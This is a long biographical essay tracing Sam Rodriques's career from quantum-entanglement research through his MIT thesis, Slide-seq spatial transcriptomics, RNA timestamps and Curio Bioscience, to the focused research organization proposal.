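# Sam Rodriques: from physics and neuroengineering to FutureHouse

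## Physics training and doctoral research in Ed Boyden's group at MIT

Samuel Gordon Rodriques is a physicist and bioengineer who heads FutureHouse, a San Francisco nonprofit that builds AI systems to do biological research, and Edison Scientific, a company that applies such a system to drug discovery. He earned a physics degree from Haverford College in Pennsylvania in 2013, then a master's degree from the University of Cambridge, and a doctorate in physics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in spring 2019. He was then entrepreneur in residence at Petri, a biotechnology accelerator in Boston, before opening a laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London in January 2021, according to the Allen Institute's *Sam Rodriques*. He and Andrew White founded FutureHouse in November 2023, and he left the Crick in April 2025 (Rodriques, 2025).

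### Haverford and Cambridge

At Haverford, Rodriques studied under the physicists Stephon Alexander and Peter Love. With Love, he studied quantum entanglement, a link between the states of separate particles that classical physics cannot reproduce, and whether it plays a significant part in biological processes such as photosynthesis. According to Haverford College's *Samuel Rodriques '13 Receives Goldwater Scholarship*, he also spent a year at Fitzwilliam College, Cambridge, taking courses in applied mathematics and theoretical physics, and worked on quantum information at Harvard in the summer of 2011. He was one of 282 Goldwater Scholars chosen from 1,123 nominees, and he then planned to do a doctorate in theoretical physics or applied mathematics.

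By his final year, Rodriques's plan had changed, and he was interested in how growing computing power could help explain the brain. In January 2013 he won a Churchill Scholarship, which pays for one year of graduate study at Cambridge, and in April he won a Hertz Fellowship, which went to 15 of more than 700 applicants. Lotozo reported in *Samuel Rodriques '13 Named Hertz Fellow* that the Hertz was worth over $250,000, ran for up to five years and came without the usual restrictions on research topic. Rodriques already had a place at MIT, but he deferred the Hertz for a year to take an M.Phil. in computational biology at Cambridge.

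Later biographies list a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship for Rodriques, but in April 2013 he had only an honorable mention from that programme, so he presumably won the fellowship in a later round. Sources also differ on the subject of his Cambridge degree. Lotozo reported that he planned to study computational biology, while The Org's *Samuel G. Rodriques* and WorldCity's *Sam Rodriques*, both career summaries of unclear origin, list engineering and neuroscience. All three give the degree as an M.Phil.

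### Calculating the entanglement of mixed states

The physics of these years led to a paper with Love and the Cambridge mathematician Nilanjana Datta. Rodriques, Datta and Love, in *Bounding Polynomial Entanglement Measures for Mixed States* (2013), worked out a quick way to estimate how much entanglement a noisy quantum system contains. (The online copy carries a later date, October 2018.)

A pure state describes a quantum system as completely as possible. Laboratory systems are noisy, so the best available description is usually a mixed state, which is a list of pure states with a probability for each. For a pure state of a few qubits (two-level quantum systems, the counterparts of bits), a formula often gives the entanglement directly. Mixed states are harder because many different lists describe the same physical situation. For example, no measurement can distinguish an equal mixture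 of the entangled states (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 and (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2 from an equal mixture of the unentangled states |00⟩ (both qubits 0) and |11⟩ (both qubits 1).

Physicists therefore define the entanglement of a mixed state ρ as the lowest average that any valid list gives:

E(ρ) = min Σ pᵢ E(ψᵢ)

Here the pure state ψᵢ occurs with probability pᵢ, and the minimum runs over every list that reproduces ρ. Finding the minimum is slow because a search has to adjust all the pure states in a list together, and the best list may contain as many as d² of them, where the rank d is the smallest number of pure states that can make up the mixed state. An earlier method, from a 2012 paper by Jing Zhu, Love, Rodriques and others, used steepest descent, which improves a starting list in small steps. The method's running time grew as d⁸ log d, so doubling the rank multiplied the work by more than 256.

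Rodriques and colleagues settled for an upper bound on the minimum. They tested the idea on the three-tangle, which measures the entanglement that three qubits share jointly and that pairs of them cannot account for. Some three-qubit states are entangled and still have a three-tangle of zero, so what the algorithm strips away is, strictly, whatever scores zero on the chosen measure. It has four steps:

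1. Find several pure states that could appear in a list for ρ and that have zero three-tangle. At least one always exists. When two pure states combine in varying proportions, the three-tangle of the result depends on the roots of a polynomial in one complex number, and such a polynomial must have a root.
2. Mix these states equally and subtract the mixture from ρ, stopping just before the remainder would imply negative probabilities. At that point the remainder has a lower rank than ρ.
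3. Do the same to the remainder. The rank falls in every round, so the process ends with a single pure state ψ.
4. Calculate the three-tangle of ψ and multiply it by p, the share of the original mixture that ψ makes up.

Everything removed along the way contributes nothing to the average, so E(ρ) ≤ p E(ψ). This is only an upper bound because the algorithm produces one valid list, and another may give a lower average. The first step chooses states partly at random, so they ran the procedure 200 times on each mixed state and kept the lowest value.

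The new method's running time grows in proportion to d. On 240 random states of rank five, it averaged 4.2 seconds, against 125.2 seconds for steepest descent, and its bound was looser by 0.0116 on average. At rank eight, the highest possible for three qubits, the new method took 7.5 seconds, while they expected steepest descent to need about ten days. The loss of accuracy is substantial relative to the three-tangle of random mixed states, which is usually small. At rank four, the average gap between the two methods was 0.0164, and the median three-tangle was only about 0.02.

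They also tested the method on 20,000 rank-two mixtures for which theorists had an exact formula. The average error was 0.025. Where the true value was zero, the algorithm returned exactly zero 63% of the time, while steepest descent did not return exactly zero.

An upper bound cannot prove that any entanglement is present, so Rodriques and colleagues also used a lower bound by the physicists Eltschka and Siewert. It was above zero for only 8.5% of random rank-two states, 126 of 10,000 rank-three states, and none at ranks seven and eight. They concluded that bounding random states from both sides does not work above rank two. The paper's practical contribution is a fast way to compute an upper bound on the three-tangle for states that steepest descent could not handle in reasonable time.

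### The move to neuroscience

Rodriques has since explained that he changed fields because he came to feel that physics had too few unsolved problems left, according to *Can we automate science?*, a 2024 Freethink interview. He told the interviewer that biology has "such a rich supply of great mysteries", at least among "things that are actually accessible". The word "accessible" limits his claim to problems on which a researcher can make progress. That is easier to defend than the claim that physics had no unsolved problems at all, which is the show's own wording in the notes to the Gradient Dissent podcast episode *He Raised $70M to Cure Every Disease With AI* (2026).

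Both accounts date from more than ten years after the event, and the Haverford record suggests that the shift was more gradual. The entanglement work was already done with photosynthesis in mind. When he won the Goldwater, Rodriques told Haverford College that physics appealed to him partly because its methods could be applied to things like traffic jams and the spread of disease.

At MIT, Rodriques joined Edward Boyden's laboratory, which develops tools for studying the brain. Winn writes in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* that Rodriques wanted to understand the brain's inner workings. Explaining how a neural circuit works requires measuring at least three things: which neurons fire and when, what types they are, and how they connect. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, so a method that handles a few cells at a time can cover very little of it.

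Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, but each type of cell uses a different selection of them. Neurons differ from liver cells in this way, and types of neuron differ from one another. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into RNA, a molecule similar to DNA. Researchers measure these copies to study gene expression, which means which genes a cell is using. In RNA sequencing, they extract the RNA from a sample, usually convert it to DNA, read millions of the molecules in parallel and match each one to the gene it came from. Single-cell RNA sequencing does this for each cell separately, so that researchers can group cells with similar expression into types. It normally requires taking the tissue apart, which destroys the record of where each cell was.

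### The thesis

The doctoral thesis, *Mapping cell types, dynamics, and connections in neural circuits*, collects several attempts to make these measurements on a large scale. Three of them reformulate a question about the brain so that it can be answered with a sequencing machine. They had reached very different stages by 2019, and Rodriques (2019) mostly distinguishes these stages in the abstract.

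Two of the projects concern neural activity. One is a nanofabricated device for recording electrical signals, which Rodriques presents as a design. The other is an approach to writing neural activity into the sequence of RNA molecules, so that researchers could recover it later by sequencing. Related work produced RNA timestamps, a way to estimate the age of RNA molecules. In 2016 Rodriques and Adam Marblestone, another Hertz Fellow at the MIT Media Lab, had also proposed recording activity optically, with light sent through optical fibres deep in the brain. The Hertz Foundation's *Sam Rodriques* lists this idea as a possible way to map activity widely.

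The thesis presents a working method for studying cell types, Slide-seq, which records where in a tissue each measured RNA molecule came from. It also presents a method of barcoding neurons to study their connections. A DNA barcode is a short known sequence attached to molecules so that their origin can be identified later. If every neuron carried its own barcode, sequencing could in principle show which cell a piece of wiring belonged to. Rodriques describes high-throughput circuit mapping as the goal of this work, so the barcodes are a step towards a wiring diagram, which the thesis does not claim to have produced.

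A further project offers an approach to reading the sequence of single protein molecules. Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, and measuring RNA gives only indirect information about them. The Hertz Foundation profile from the Crick years lists protein sequencing and brain mapping among the things Rodriques continued to work on after the doctorate.

The last chapter proposes well-funded research projects with clear goals and limited lifetimes, to run alongside academic science. Rodriques also left the doctorate doubting that better instruments alone would be enough to understand the brain. He later told Winn that even if scientists had all the necessary information about the brain, nobody would know it, because nobody has time to read the literature.

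Rodriques's doctorate is in physics, despite its subject matter. MIT's record lists Boyden and Jeff Gore, a physicist who works on biological systems, as advisors, and Jeremy England and Leonid Mirny completed the committee, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Sam Rodriques Dissertation Defense*. The Hertz Foundation's *Samuel Rodriques* gives the field as "Biology" in its education list, which looks like an error because the biography above it gives physics. The foundation awarded its 2019 thesis prize to Rodriques and Jenny Schloss for tools to study biological processes.

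### Implosion fabrication

One of Rodriques's thesis projects was implosion fabrication, a process for building a three-dimensional object at a size that is easy to work with and then shrinking it. *3D nanofabrication by volumetric deposition and controlled shrinkage of patterned scaffolds* (Oran, Rodriques and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the process, which has uses well outside neuroscience.

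Makers of very small structures had two main options at the time, and both were restrictive. Etching with light gives flat patterns, and stacking those into a solid object is slow. Direct 3D printing at the nanoscale worked only with specialised materials such as plastics, and only for shapes that hold themselves up, which allows a pyramid but rules out a linked chain. The way round this came from expansion microscopy, a technique from Boyden's laboratory in which researchers embed brain tissue in a gel and swell it until an ordinary microscope can resolve the details. Implosion fabrication runs the swelling backwards. MIT's announcement, *Team invents method to shrink objects to the nanoscale* (2018), sets out the procedure:

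1. The researchers start with a swollen gel of polyacrylate, the absorbent material in diapers, and soak it in a solution of fluorescein, a dye.
2. They scan a laser through the gel in the desired pattern. The dye bonds to the gel only where the light activates it, and with a two-photon microscope that happens only at the focus of the beam, so they can draw at any depth.
3. The bonded dye molecules serve as anchors. The researchers add a material that attaches to them, such as gold nanoparticles, DNA or quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals).
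4. They add acid. The polymer chains in the gel carry negative charges that push them apart, and the acid blocks those charges, so the gel contracts. Drying then leaves a solid.

The gel shrinks tenfold in each dimension, or a thousandfold in volume. Many biology laboratories already own a laser that can make a line 500 nanometres wide, which shrinks to 50 nanometres. Chemicals can easily enter the gel while it is loose and watery, and the shrinking then packs the added material densely. Because the gel holds every part in place throughout, the parts do not need to touch or support one another.

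Oran and colleagues used the process to make highly conductive silver structures inside an acrylic scaffold, with resolution in the tens of nanometres. Objects of about one cubic millimetre could have a resolution of 50 nanometres, but those of one cubic centimetre were limited to about 500 nanometres, which the team hoped to improve. They expected the first uses to be in optics, such as specialised lenses, and thought nanoscale electronics and robots would take longer. The silver structures showed that the manufacturing method worked, but the team had not yet used it to make a working lens or neural probe.

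Rodriques shares credit for the invention. The paper has nine authors, and the Boyden group's publication page lists Daniel Oran and Rodriques, both graduate students at the time, as equal contributors, and does the same for the two senior authors, Marblestone and Boyden. In a note on that page, Oran and colleagues thank Dana Gretton, whom the printed acknowledgments omitted, for work on how quickly fluorescein binds to the gel and on future automation of the process.

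## Slide-seq and the measurement of gene expression in space and time

Spatial transcriptomics measures gene expression together with its location in the tissue. Rodriques's main contribution to this field is Slide-seq, the mapping method from his thesis, which appeared in *Science* in March 2019.

Until then, researchers had to choose between fine spatial detail and coverage of all genes. Imaging methods attach fluorescent probes to RNA inside the tissue and can locate molecules within a single cell, but they need specialised equipment, and researchers have to select the genes in advance. Other methods covered all genes at once by laying the tissue on a glass slide covered with spots of barcoded DNA, then collecting and sequencing the RNA. The first such slide had 1,007 spots, each 100 microns across (Isik, Usta and colleagues, 2026, *Multimodal spatial omics*). Mammalian cells are around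 10 microns wide, so each spot mixed RNA from many cells. *Slide-seq* (Rodriques, Stickels and colleagues, 2019) put the resolution of these slides at hundreds of microns, too coarse to show important features of a tissue.

### How the method works

Slide-seq uses loose beads in place of fixed spots. It has four steps:

1. The researchers pack beads 10 microns wide in a single layer onto a rubber-coated glass coverslip. Every bead carries many copies of its own DNA barcode. They call the finished disc a puck.
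2. The beads settle at random, so the researchers have to find out which bead is where. They sequence the barcodes in place, with a chemistry that shows the bases as colours, and photograph the puck as they go.
3. They cut a slice 10 microns thick from frozen tissue and lay it on the puck. RNA leaves the tissue and sticks to the beads beneath it.
4. They copy the captured RNA into DNA that includes the bead's barcode, and read the result on a standard sequencing machine. Each read identifies a gene and a barcode, and the barcode gives the position.

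Slide-seq only works if the RNA moves straight down. To check this, the team compared the dimensions of brain structures in Slide-seq data with those in images made with fluorescent probes, and detected no difference. The data also showed a layer in the mouse brain only one cell thick.

A bead does not correspond to a cell, so a further step is needed to infer cell types. The team wrote an algorithm for this, NMFreg (non-negative matrix factorisation regression). It starts from existing single-cell RNA sequencing data and extracts a characteristic pattern of expression, or signature, for each known cell type. It then describes each bead as a weighted sum of signatures:

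x ≈ a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₖsₖ, with every aⱼ ≥ 0

Here x is the expression measured on the bead, sⱼ is a signature and aⱼ is its weight. A bead with one dominant weight probably lay under a single type of cell. The results depend on the reference data, because the algorithm has no signature for a cell type that the earlier study missed.

### A mouse hippocampus in 66 slices

The largest demonstration was a three-dimensional map of one mouse hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The team cut it into slices, used every other one, and sequenced 66 pucks with a total of 1.5 million barcoded beads. NMFreg matched about half of the beads, 770,000, to a single cell type each. After the team aligned the slices by computer, sets of marker genes for six cell types appeared in the expected places.

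Processing the slices took about 40 person-hours, or 36 minutes each. Sequencing, the main expense, cost roughly $200 to $500 per puck, or $13,200 to $33,000 for all 66, which is about one or two cents per bead. The labour figure excludes making the pucks, and the cost covers only sequencing, so a laboratory starting from nothing would have needed considerably more labour and money.

Rodriques and colleagues say they covered a volume of 39 cubic millimetres. That is hard to reconcile with their other figures, because 66 slices spaced 20 microns apart span only 1.3 mm. If these pucks were 3 mm across, like the one they describe for the cerebellum, the volume would be about 9 cubic millimetres.

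### Findings in the cerebellum and the injured brain

The team used the cerebellum to test whether Slide-seq could find anything new. Its Purkinje cells, large neurons that lie in a thin layer, form alternating bands that differ in expression of a gene called *Aldoc*. Nobody knew how many other genes followed the same pattern, and single-cell studies had not detected it. The team found 669 genes whose expression varied non-randomly across the Purkinje layer, 126 of which followed the *Aldoc* bands or their inverse. Genes with the inverse pattern included four for potassium channels, which may help explain why neurons in neighbouring bands differ electrically.

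One banded gene, *Mybpc1*, is active in Bergmann glia, a type of support cell. Separate imaging data showed the same bands. The team concluded that the bands divide several types of cerebellar cell into subpopulations. Earlier work had linked the *Aldoc* pattern only to Purkinje cells.

They also followed how mouse brains respond to a wound. Two hours after the injury, only the levels of ribosomal RNA and the gene *Fos* varied with distance from the damage. By three days, immune cells had gathered in the wound. A band of dividing cells about 92 microns thick surrounded them, with astrocytes (another type of support cell) beyond it. At two weeks, the astrocytes had formed a scar about 37 microns thick, and microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, reached about 39 microns past it into tissue rich in neurons.

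Neurons switch on certain genes when they are active, and these genes were also elevated at both three days and two weeks, in a region about 0.7 mm wide. This suggests that an injury affects neural activity well outside the wound. Each thickness is based on only three to six measurements, and the time points come from different animals because the method requires killing the mouse.

### Sensitivity and later methods

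Two weaknesses limited the original method. First, many beads picked up RNA from more than one cell type. Across seven cerebellar pucks, 65.8% of beads matched a single cell type and 32.6% carried RNA from two. Second, the beads missed most of the RNA. *SPARK-X*, a paper on statistical methods, analyzes a table of 25,551 beads and 17,729 genes from one cerebellar puck, in which 99.46% of the entries were zero, so the average bead registered only about 96 genes. Some zeros are real, because no cell uses every gene, but data this sparse make weakly expressed genes hard to study.

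The group at the Broad Institute, a research centre run with MIT and Harvard, addressed the second problem with Slide-seqV2, described in *Highly sensitive spatial transcriptomics at near-cellular resolution with Slide-seqV2* (Stickels, Murray and colleagues, 2021). They improved the beads, the reading of their positions and the chemistry that prepares RNA for sequencing. They suspected that leftover tissue was blocking a reaction needed to amplify the DNA copies, so they added a step that did not depend on it. In mouse embryos, the median bead now yielded 550 RNA molecules, up from 59. They reported a roughly tenfold gain over Slide-seq and about half the capture rate of single-cell RNA sequencing, which implies that the original version had captured about 5% as much RNA as the single-cell method.

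Slide-seqV2 did well in a comparison by a mostly outside group. You, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic comparison of sequencing-based spatial transcriptomic methods*, tested 11 methods on mouse tissue in 35 experiments. When they reduced every dataset to the same number of reads, Slide-seqV2 detected the most RNA in the embryonic eye and the third most in the hippocampus. It also had the least sideways spread of RNA in the brain. Its main drawback was its small capture area, which could hold only part of a brain section, while that of the competing method Stereo-seq could hold nearly half a brain.

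*Spatial Transcriptomics in Breast Cancer*, a July 2026 review, nevertheless lists low sensitivity per spot as a drawback of Slide-seqV2. The two judgements are compatible because You et al. compared equal areas of tissue, and a 10-micron bead covers about a thirtieth of the area of a 55-micron spot on Visium, 10x Genomics' standard product.

Chen and Macosko's laboratories developed Slide-tags to avoid the problem of beads that mix RNA from several cells. Ultraviolet light releases barcodes from the beads into the tissue, where they attach to the nuclei of nearby cells. The researchers then sequence each nucleus separately, so each profile comes from a single nucleus. *Slide-tags enables single-nucleus barcoding* (2024) reports positions accurate to within 10 microns in the mouse hippocampus.

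By 2026, Slide-seq no longer had the finest resolution among methods that cover all genes. The table draws on Isik and colleagues and on *Spatial Multi-Omics Integration with Mass Spectrometry Imaging*, a November 2026 review.

| Method | Readout | Finest unit | Genes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide-seqV2 | Sequencing | 10-micron beads | All |
| Visium | Sequencing | 55-micron spots | All |
| Visium HD | Sequencing | 2-micron squares | All |
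| Stereo-seq | Sequencing | Spots 0.5 microns apart | All |
| Xenium | Imaging | Single RNA molecules | Up to about 5,000 |
| CosMx | Imaging | Single RNA molecules | About 6,000 or 19,000, depending on the version |

Advances in both kinds of method have therefore made the choice that researchers faced before 2019 much less stark. Visium is the most widely used commercial sequencing-based platform, according to *Spatial transcriptomics in Alzheimer's disease* (June 2026), and Visium HD followed in 2024. A 2025 benchmark of high-resolution platforms covered Visium HD, Stereo-seq, Xenium and CosMx but not Slide-seq. Developers of new methods still compare them with Slide-seqV2, as in *Integrating single-nucleus barcoding with spatial transcriptomics via Stamp-seq* (February 2026).

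### Credit for Slide-seq

The 2019 paper has ten authors. Rodriques and Robert Stickels share first authorship, and Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who led the work at the Broad Institute, share senior authorship. Boyden is not an author but is thanked in the acknowledgments for his support. A patent application lists Rodriques, Stickels, Carly Martin, Chen and Macosko as inventors. The beads resemble those of Drop-seq, a single-cell method that Macosko and others published in 2015.

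Rodriques is also not an author of the Slide-seqV2 paper, so credit for the gain in sensitivity belongs to Stickels, Chen, Macosko and their co-authors. Some accounts give Rodriques too little credit for the original Slide-seq. GEN's *Curio Begins Testing Commercial Spatial Barcoding Technology for Single Cell Sequencing*, a trade-press article, attributes Slide-seq to Macosko's and Chen's laboratories and does not mention either first author.

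### Curio Bioscience

Other laboratories began asking for help with Slide-seq as soon as the paper appeared, and Chen's group could not keep up. The inventors looked for investors for a company that would supply the technology. Venture capital firms were more interested in keeping it in-house to discover drugs, Chen said in GEN's *Slide-seq Hits the Spatial Biology Market as Curio Seeker*. In early 2021 an incubator introduced Chen, Macosko and Rodriques to Stephen Fodor, a co-founder of the DNA-chip company Affymetrix, and they started Curio Bioscience that year.

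Curio Bioscience named Rodriques as one of its three academic co-founders, with Macosko and Chen, in February 2023, when it launched its first kit, and again that September. Fodor was chief executive, Ari Chaney was chief operating officer and Christina Fan was chief technology officer.

The kit, Curio Seeker, contains ready-made pucks and a file of their bead positions, so the only special equipment customers need is a sequencer. It works on any species with a sequenced genome, which appealed to Anoja Perera of the Stowers Institute, whose colleagues study flatworms and axolotls. Users also told GEN about its drawbacks. The first version needed fresh-frozen tissue, while hospitals often keep samples in formalin and wax, and it produced no photograph of the tissue to compare with the map. At Osaka University, the data were so large that a department's supercomputer ran out of memory. By November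 2023 Curio claimed more than 100 customers, and it later released Trekker, a kit based on Slide-tags.

Takara Bio (2025) announced in January 2025 that its American holding company had bought Curio, but did not give a price. Takara also inherited a patent dispute with 10x Genomics. According to MLex's *Curio Bioscience loses UPC patent case to 10x Genomics* (2025), the Unified Patent Court in Düsseldorf ruled in June 2025 that Seeker infringed part of a 10x patent, barred its sale in Germany, France and Sweden, and ordered a recall of kits already supplied to commercial customers.

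A jury trial over five further patents was due to begin in Delaware in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *10x Gene-Expression Patent Trial Nixed as Curio Deal Nears* (2026) reported that the judge cancelled it after the companies reached an agreement in principle, and ip fray's *10x settles with Curio, immediately goes on to sue Element Biosciences* later described the case as settled. Takara Bio announced that it had moved production of Seeker and Trekker into its own factories by October 2025.

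### RNA timestamps

Slide-seq adds location to RNA sequencing, but it still captures only one moment, because sequencing destroys the cell. RNA timestamps, which Rodriques worked on during his doctorate, add information about time. *RNA timestamps identify the age of single molecules in RNA sequencing* (2020) describes the method. Rodriques and Linlin Chen share first authorship. Boyden and Fei Chen directed the work jointly, a senior role Boyden did not have in Slide-seq.

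Existing methods gave limited information about timing. Chemical labels mark RNA made during one chosen window, and another technique estimates only whether expression is rising or falling at the moment of measurement. Researchers had also built systems that record events in a cell's DNA, but those work over days, while cells usually respond to a stimulus within hours.

The timestamp is a stretch of RNA that changes steadily as it ages. Rodriques and colleagues attached it to the end of a gene they had put into the cells. The timestamp contains many adenosines (the letter A in RNA) and several loops that a particular viral protein binds. They fused that protein to the active part of ADAR2, a human enzyme that converts adenosine into inosine. The fused enzyme binds the loops and converts nearby adenosines one by one. A sequencing machine reads inosine as G, so the number of As that are read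 as G gives a rough estimate of the RNA's age.

To calibrate this clock, the team switched the gene on for one hour in human kidney cells, stopped all RNA production with a drug, and collected cells at intervals up to 12 hours. The edits are random, so molecules of the same age carry different numbers of them. The 95% confidence interval for a single molecule's age was about 2.7 hours wide.

A cell usually holds many copies of an RNA, and combining them gives a better estimate. From the calibration, the team knew the distribution hₖ(n), which is the share of molecules from hour k that carry n edits. For a new sample with distribution h(n), an algorithm looks for the weights wₖ that minimise

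Σₙ [h(n) − Σₖ wₖhₖ(n)]², with every wₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ wₖ = 1

The weight wₖ is then the estimated share of the RNA made in hour k. The average error was 1.9 hours with one molecule and about 1.5 hours with four.

This approach can also separate two events. The team activated one gene with light and another with a drug four hours later, then pooled the RNA. The algorithm found two distinct peaks 44.5% of the time from ten molecules and 90.5% of the time from 200. In another test, the team switched on a gene one, two or four hours before sequencing and grouped 659 cells by their edits alone. About 75% of the cells fell into the correct group, compared with about a third expected by chance. That figure excludes cells with few edits, which may have lacked the enzyme.

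The team also linked the timestamp to *Fos*, a gene that neurons switch on when they are active, and used it to estimate how long ago they had stimulated neurons in a dish. This was the closest they came to the thesis's aim of reading past neural activity by sequencing. But the neurons had high *Fos* activity even without stimulation, so the result is more a demonstration of the idea than a usable recorder.

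Calibration is a harder problem. The enzyme worked faster in a mouse cell line than in the human one. The team did not determine why, and they had to rescale the counts to correct for the difference. They left open whether a calibration from cultured cells would hold in a living animal. Their simulations also suggested that reconstructing a gradual rise in expression, rather than a short burst, might require thousands of molecules.

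A researcher named Henkel told the Norwegian medical journal Tidsskriftet in 2021 that the method was so far limited to certain genes in a cell line, but thought that others could develop the principle further. Rodriques's laboratory continued the work, and its project page, *RNA Timestamps*, lists funding from an Impetus award in 2021. A later method called T2 also uses RNA editing to infer age. Its developers applied it to human monocytes, a type of white blood cell, and detected brief bursts of activity in the cells' own genes, according to SEQanswers' *RNA editing provides a novel way to track gene activity over time*.

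## The focused research organization proposal and the Crick laboratory

A focused research organization (FRO) is a time-limited nonprofit team, run like a startup, that builds one tool, dataset or process for other researchers to use. Rodriques set out the idea in the last chapter of his 2019 thesis. A year later, he and Adam Marblestone turned it into a proposal to the US government. Philanthropists have since funded at least ten FROs, and the British and American governments have started similar programmes. Rodriques took a post rather than running an FRO himself, joining the Francis Crick Institute in London, which he later criticised in public.

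### The argument in the thesis

In *Mapping Cell Types, Dynamics, and Connections in Neural Circuits*, Rodriques (2019) starts with projects that have little value until someone completes them on a large scale. His main example is the connectome, the full map of connections between a brain's neurons. He estimates that the microscopes for a mouse connectome would cost $5 million to $50 million. Biologists, microscopists and programmers would also have to follow a single method for years, and most of the benefit would come at the end.

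He argues that universities are badly suited to such work because journals and grant reviewers reward novelty. A method only has to work well enough to publish, so researchers have little reason to make it reliable for others. Laboratories keep unfinished work private in case a competitor publishes first. Young scientists avoid large teams because they get less credit on a paper with many authors.

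Rodriques illustrates this with three imaginary laboratories that agree to map a connectome. The tissue group spends a year studying schizophrenia because it needs a discovery to publish alongside its labelling method. The microscopy group invents a new microscope, even though existing ones might work better. A graduate student in the computing group doubts that she will be first author and switches projects. After two years, all three laboratories have good papers but are no closer to a connectome.

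Companies are better at coordinating teams, but their investors need a return. Venture funds rarely wait ten years, and US patents last only 20 years. Celera, which competed with the public Human Genome Project, raised $300 million with a plan to patent the genome. That plan would no longer work, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that natural gene sequences are not patentable. Rodriques also expected that a connectome company would end up selling microscopes, or maps of small pieces of brain, and never finish mapping a whole brain.

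His most direct evidence is MICrONS, a programme to map one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, about 0.2% of the whole brain. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, divided $100 million among three teams. The Allen Institute, which received $18.7 million, appeared to have scaled up its imaging. A collaboration between four universities and institutes received a similar sum but had produced largely unrelated papers. Rodriques could not tell how the third team was doing. His argument rests on a comparison of two teams, which may have differed in much more than their organization.

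The Allen Institute's success could also suggest that existing institutes can do this work. Rodriques replies that institutes slide back into academic habits over time, citing a retrospective from the Janelia research campus that reports this. He proposes closing each organization when its project ends.

Rodriques proposed teams of 10 to 15 people with about $5 million a year for three or four years, under leaders who hold no active academic post. Each team would commit at the start to numerical targets, preferably ones that measure capacity. For example, a team that took five years to map one cubic millimetre would need 2,500 years to map a whole mouse brain at that rate, while a team that spent those five years improving its equipment, and then mapped a tenth of a cubic millimetre in a day, would need less than 14 years. A permanent umbrella organization would start the FROs and own part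 of any companies they produced. He hoped that the government would eventually launch about 100 FROs a year, at an annual cost of $1.5 billion.

### The 2020 memo

In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (2020), addressed to the next US administration, Rodriques and Marblestone argued that some mid-sized engineering projects suit neither academia nor industry. Academic rewards favour individual credit and discourage teamwork, while commercial rewards encourage teamwork but discourage public goods, which are products that anyone can use.

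They asked for 16 FROs, four a year for four years, at a total cost of about $1 billion. Each would receive $25 million to $75 million over five to seven years. They estimated that this was roughly ten times a typical academic grant and close to what a hardware startup raises to show that a new technology works. The total implies an average of about $62 million per FRO, towards the upper end of the range.

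Each FRO would have a chief executive, full-time core staff and one goal with a defined end. The government would renew an FRO only in exceptional cases. A single programme manager could choose the projects, as at the US defence research agency DARPA, so that an idea could get funding without a consensus. The United States had already funded a few similar bodies, most recently five quantum research centres at $25 million a year each, but Rodriques and Marblestone complained that every new one needed Congress's approval.

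In the thesis, FROs would develop technology for new companies, and shares in those companies would pay for later FROs. The memo puts more weight on public use and calls for FROs to license their intellectual property or release it. New companies are only one of several things that could follow an FRO.

### Who developed the idea

Rodriques wrote the thesis chapter, but the idea came from a group. MIT (2025) traces it to conversations in Edward Boyden's laboratory among Marblestone, Rodriques and Andrew Payne, another doctoral student, who were all trying to map the brain. Boyden had also helped create a post for Marblestone at the MIT Media Lab, where Marblestone tried to combine individual research efforts into larger projects. In the foreword, Rodriques says much of the chapter came from discussions in early 2019 with Boyden, Joi Ito, Louis Kang, Jessica Traynor, Laura Deming and Daniel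 Oran, his partner on implosion fabrication. He also thanks Marblestone for reviewing the text.

Tom Kalil, whom the group met while he was a senior US government technology official, helped extend the idea beyond neuroscience. In 2020, Marblestone worked with him and interviewed scientists in dozens of fields, who described the same funding gap. The memo with Rodriques followed from that work. Marblestone then led the effort to put the proposal into practice.

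### Convergent Research and the first FROs

The memo helped attract philanthropic money. In 2021 Marblestone, Kalil and Anastasia Gamick launched Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up and supports FROs, much like the umbrella organization in the thesis. The philanthropic organization Schmidt Futures (2021) announced the launch in October, along with the first two FROs, E11 Bio and Cultivarium.

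E11 Bio, which Payne leads, is working on the example given in the thesis. Its method, PRISM, makes each neuron produce a random combination of protein tags that serves as a barcode. The researchers enlarge the tissue with expansion microscopy, the swelling technique from Boyden's laboratory, then image the tags in colour. Software uses the barcodes to tell neighbouring neurons apart, which should reduce the need for people to correct the computer's tracing. This correction accounts for more than 95% of the cost of a connectome, according to *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024).

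The first demonstration covered part of a mouse hippocampus. Its 18 tags allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations, but giving every cell in a mouse brain its own barcode would take millions or billions of combinations. Payne predicted that mapping a whole mouse connectome could be possible within five years, at a hundredth of the current cost. Those five years end at the close of 2029, so the original case for FROs is still undecided.

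Cultivarium develops tools for microorganisms that are hard to use in the laboratory, and has released software that predicts a microbe's growth conditions from its genome. The Parallel Squared Technology Institute reported a method that increases the number of samples in a single protein analysis almost thirtyfold. Marblestone and Rodriques were interviewed in December 2025 for the Federation of American Scientists' *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*. Marblestone said that Convergent had launched ten FROs and that more than 30 philanthropic organizations had funded FROs at various stages.

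Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, predates the mathematics FRO that developed it further. MIT describes Lean as the FRO's release, but Convergent identified it as a useful existing platform during its early planning, according to Marblestone and Gamick (2025) in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*. The credit for inventing Lean therefore belongs to its original designers. Google DeepMind used Lean in 2024 to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

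### Objections and experience

An early worry was that good scientists would not join an organization that offered neither tenure nor shares. Marblestone and Gamick report that recruitment has not been an obstacle. FROs have hired heads of academic departments and people who helped found corporate laboratories, although they struggle to match technology companies' pay for the best-paid positions. Marblestone and Gamick co-founded Convergent and have an interest in its success, so the problems they admit to are more informative than the successes they report.

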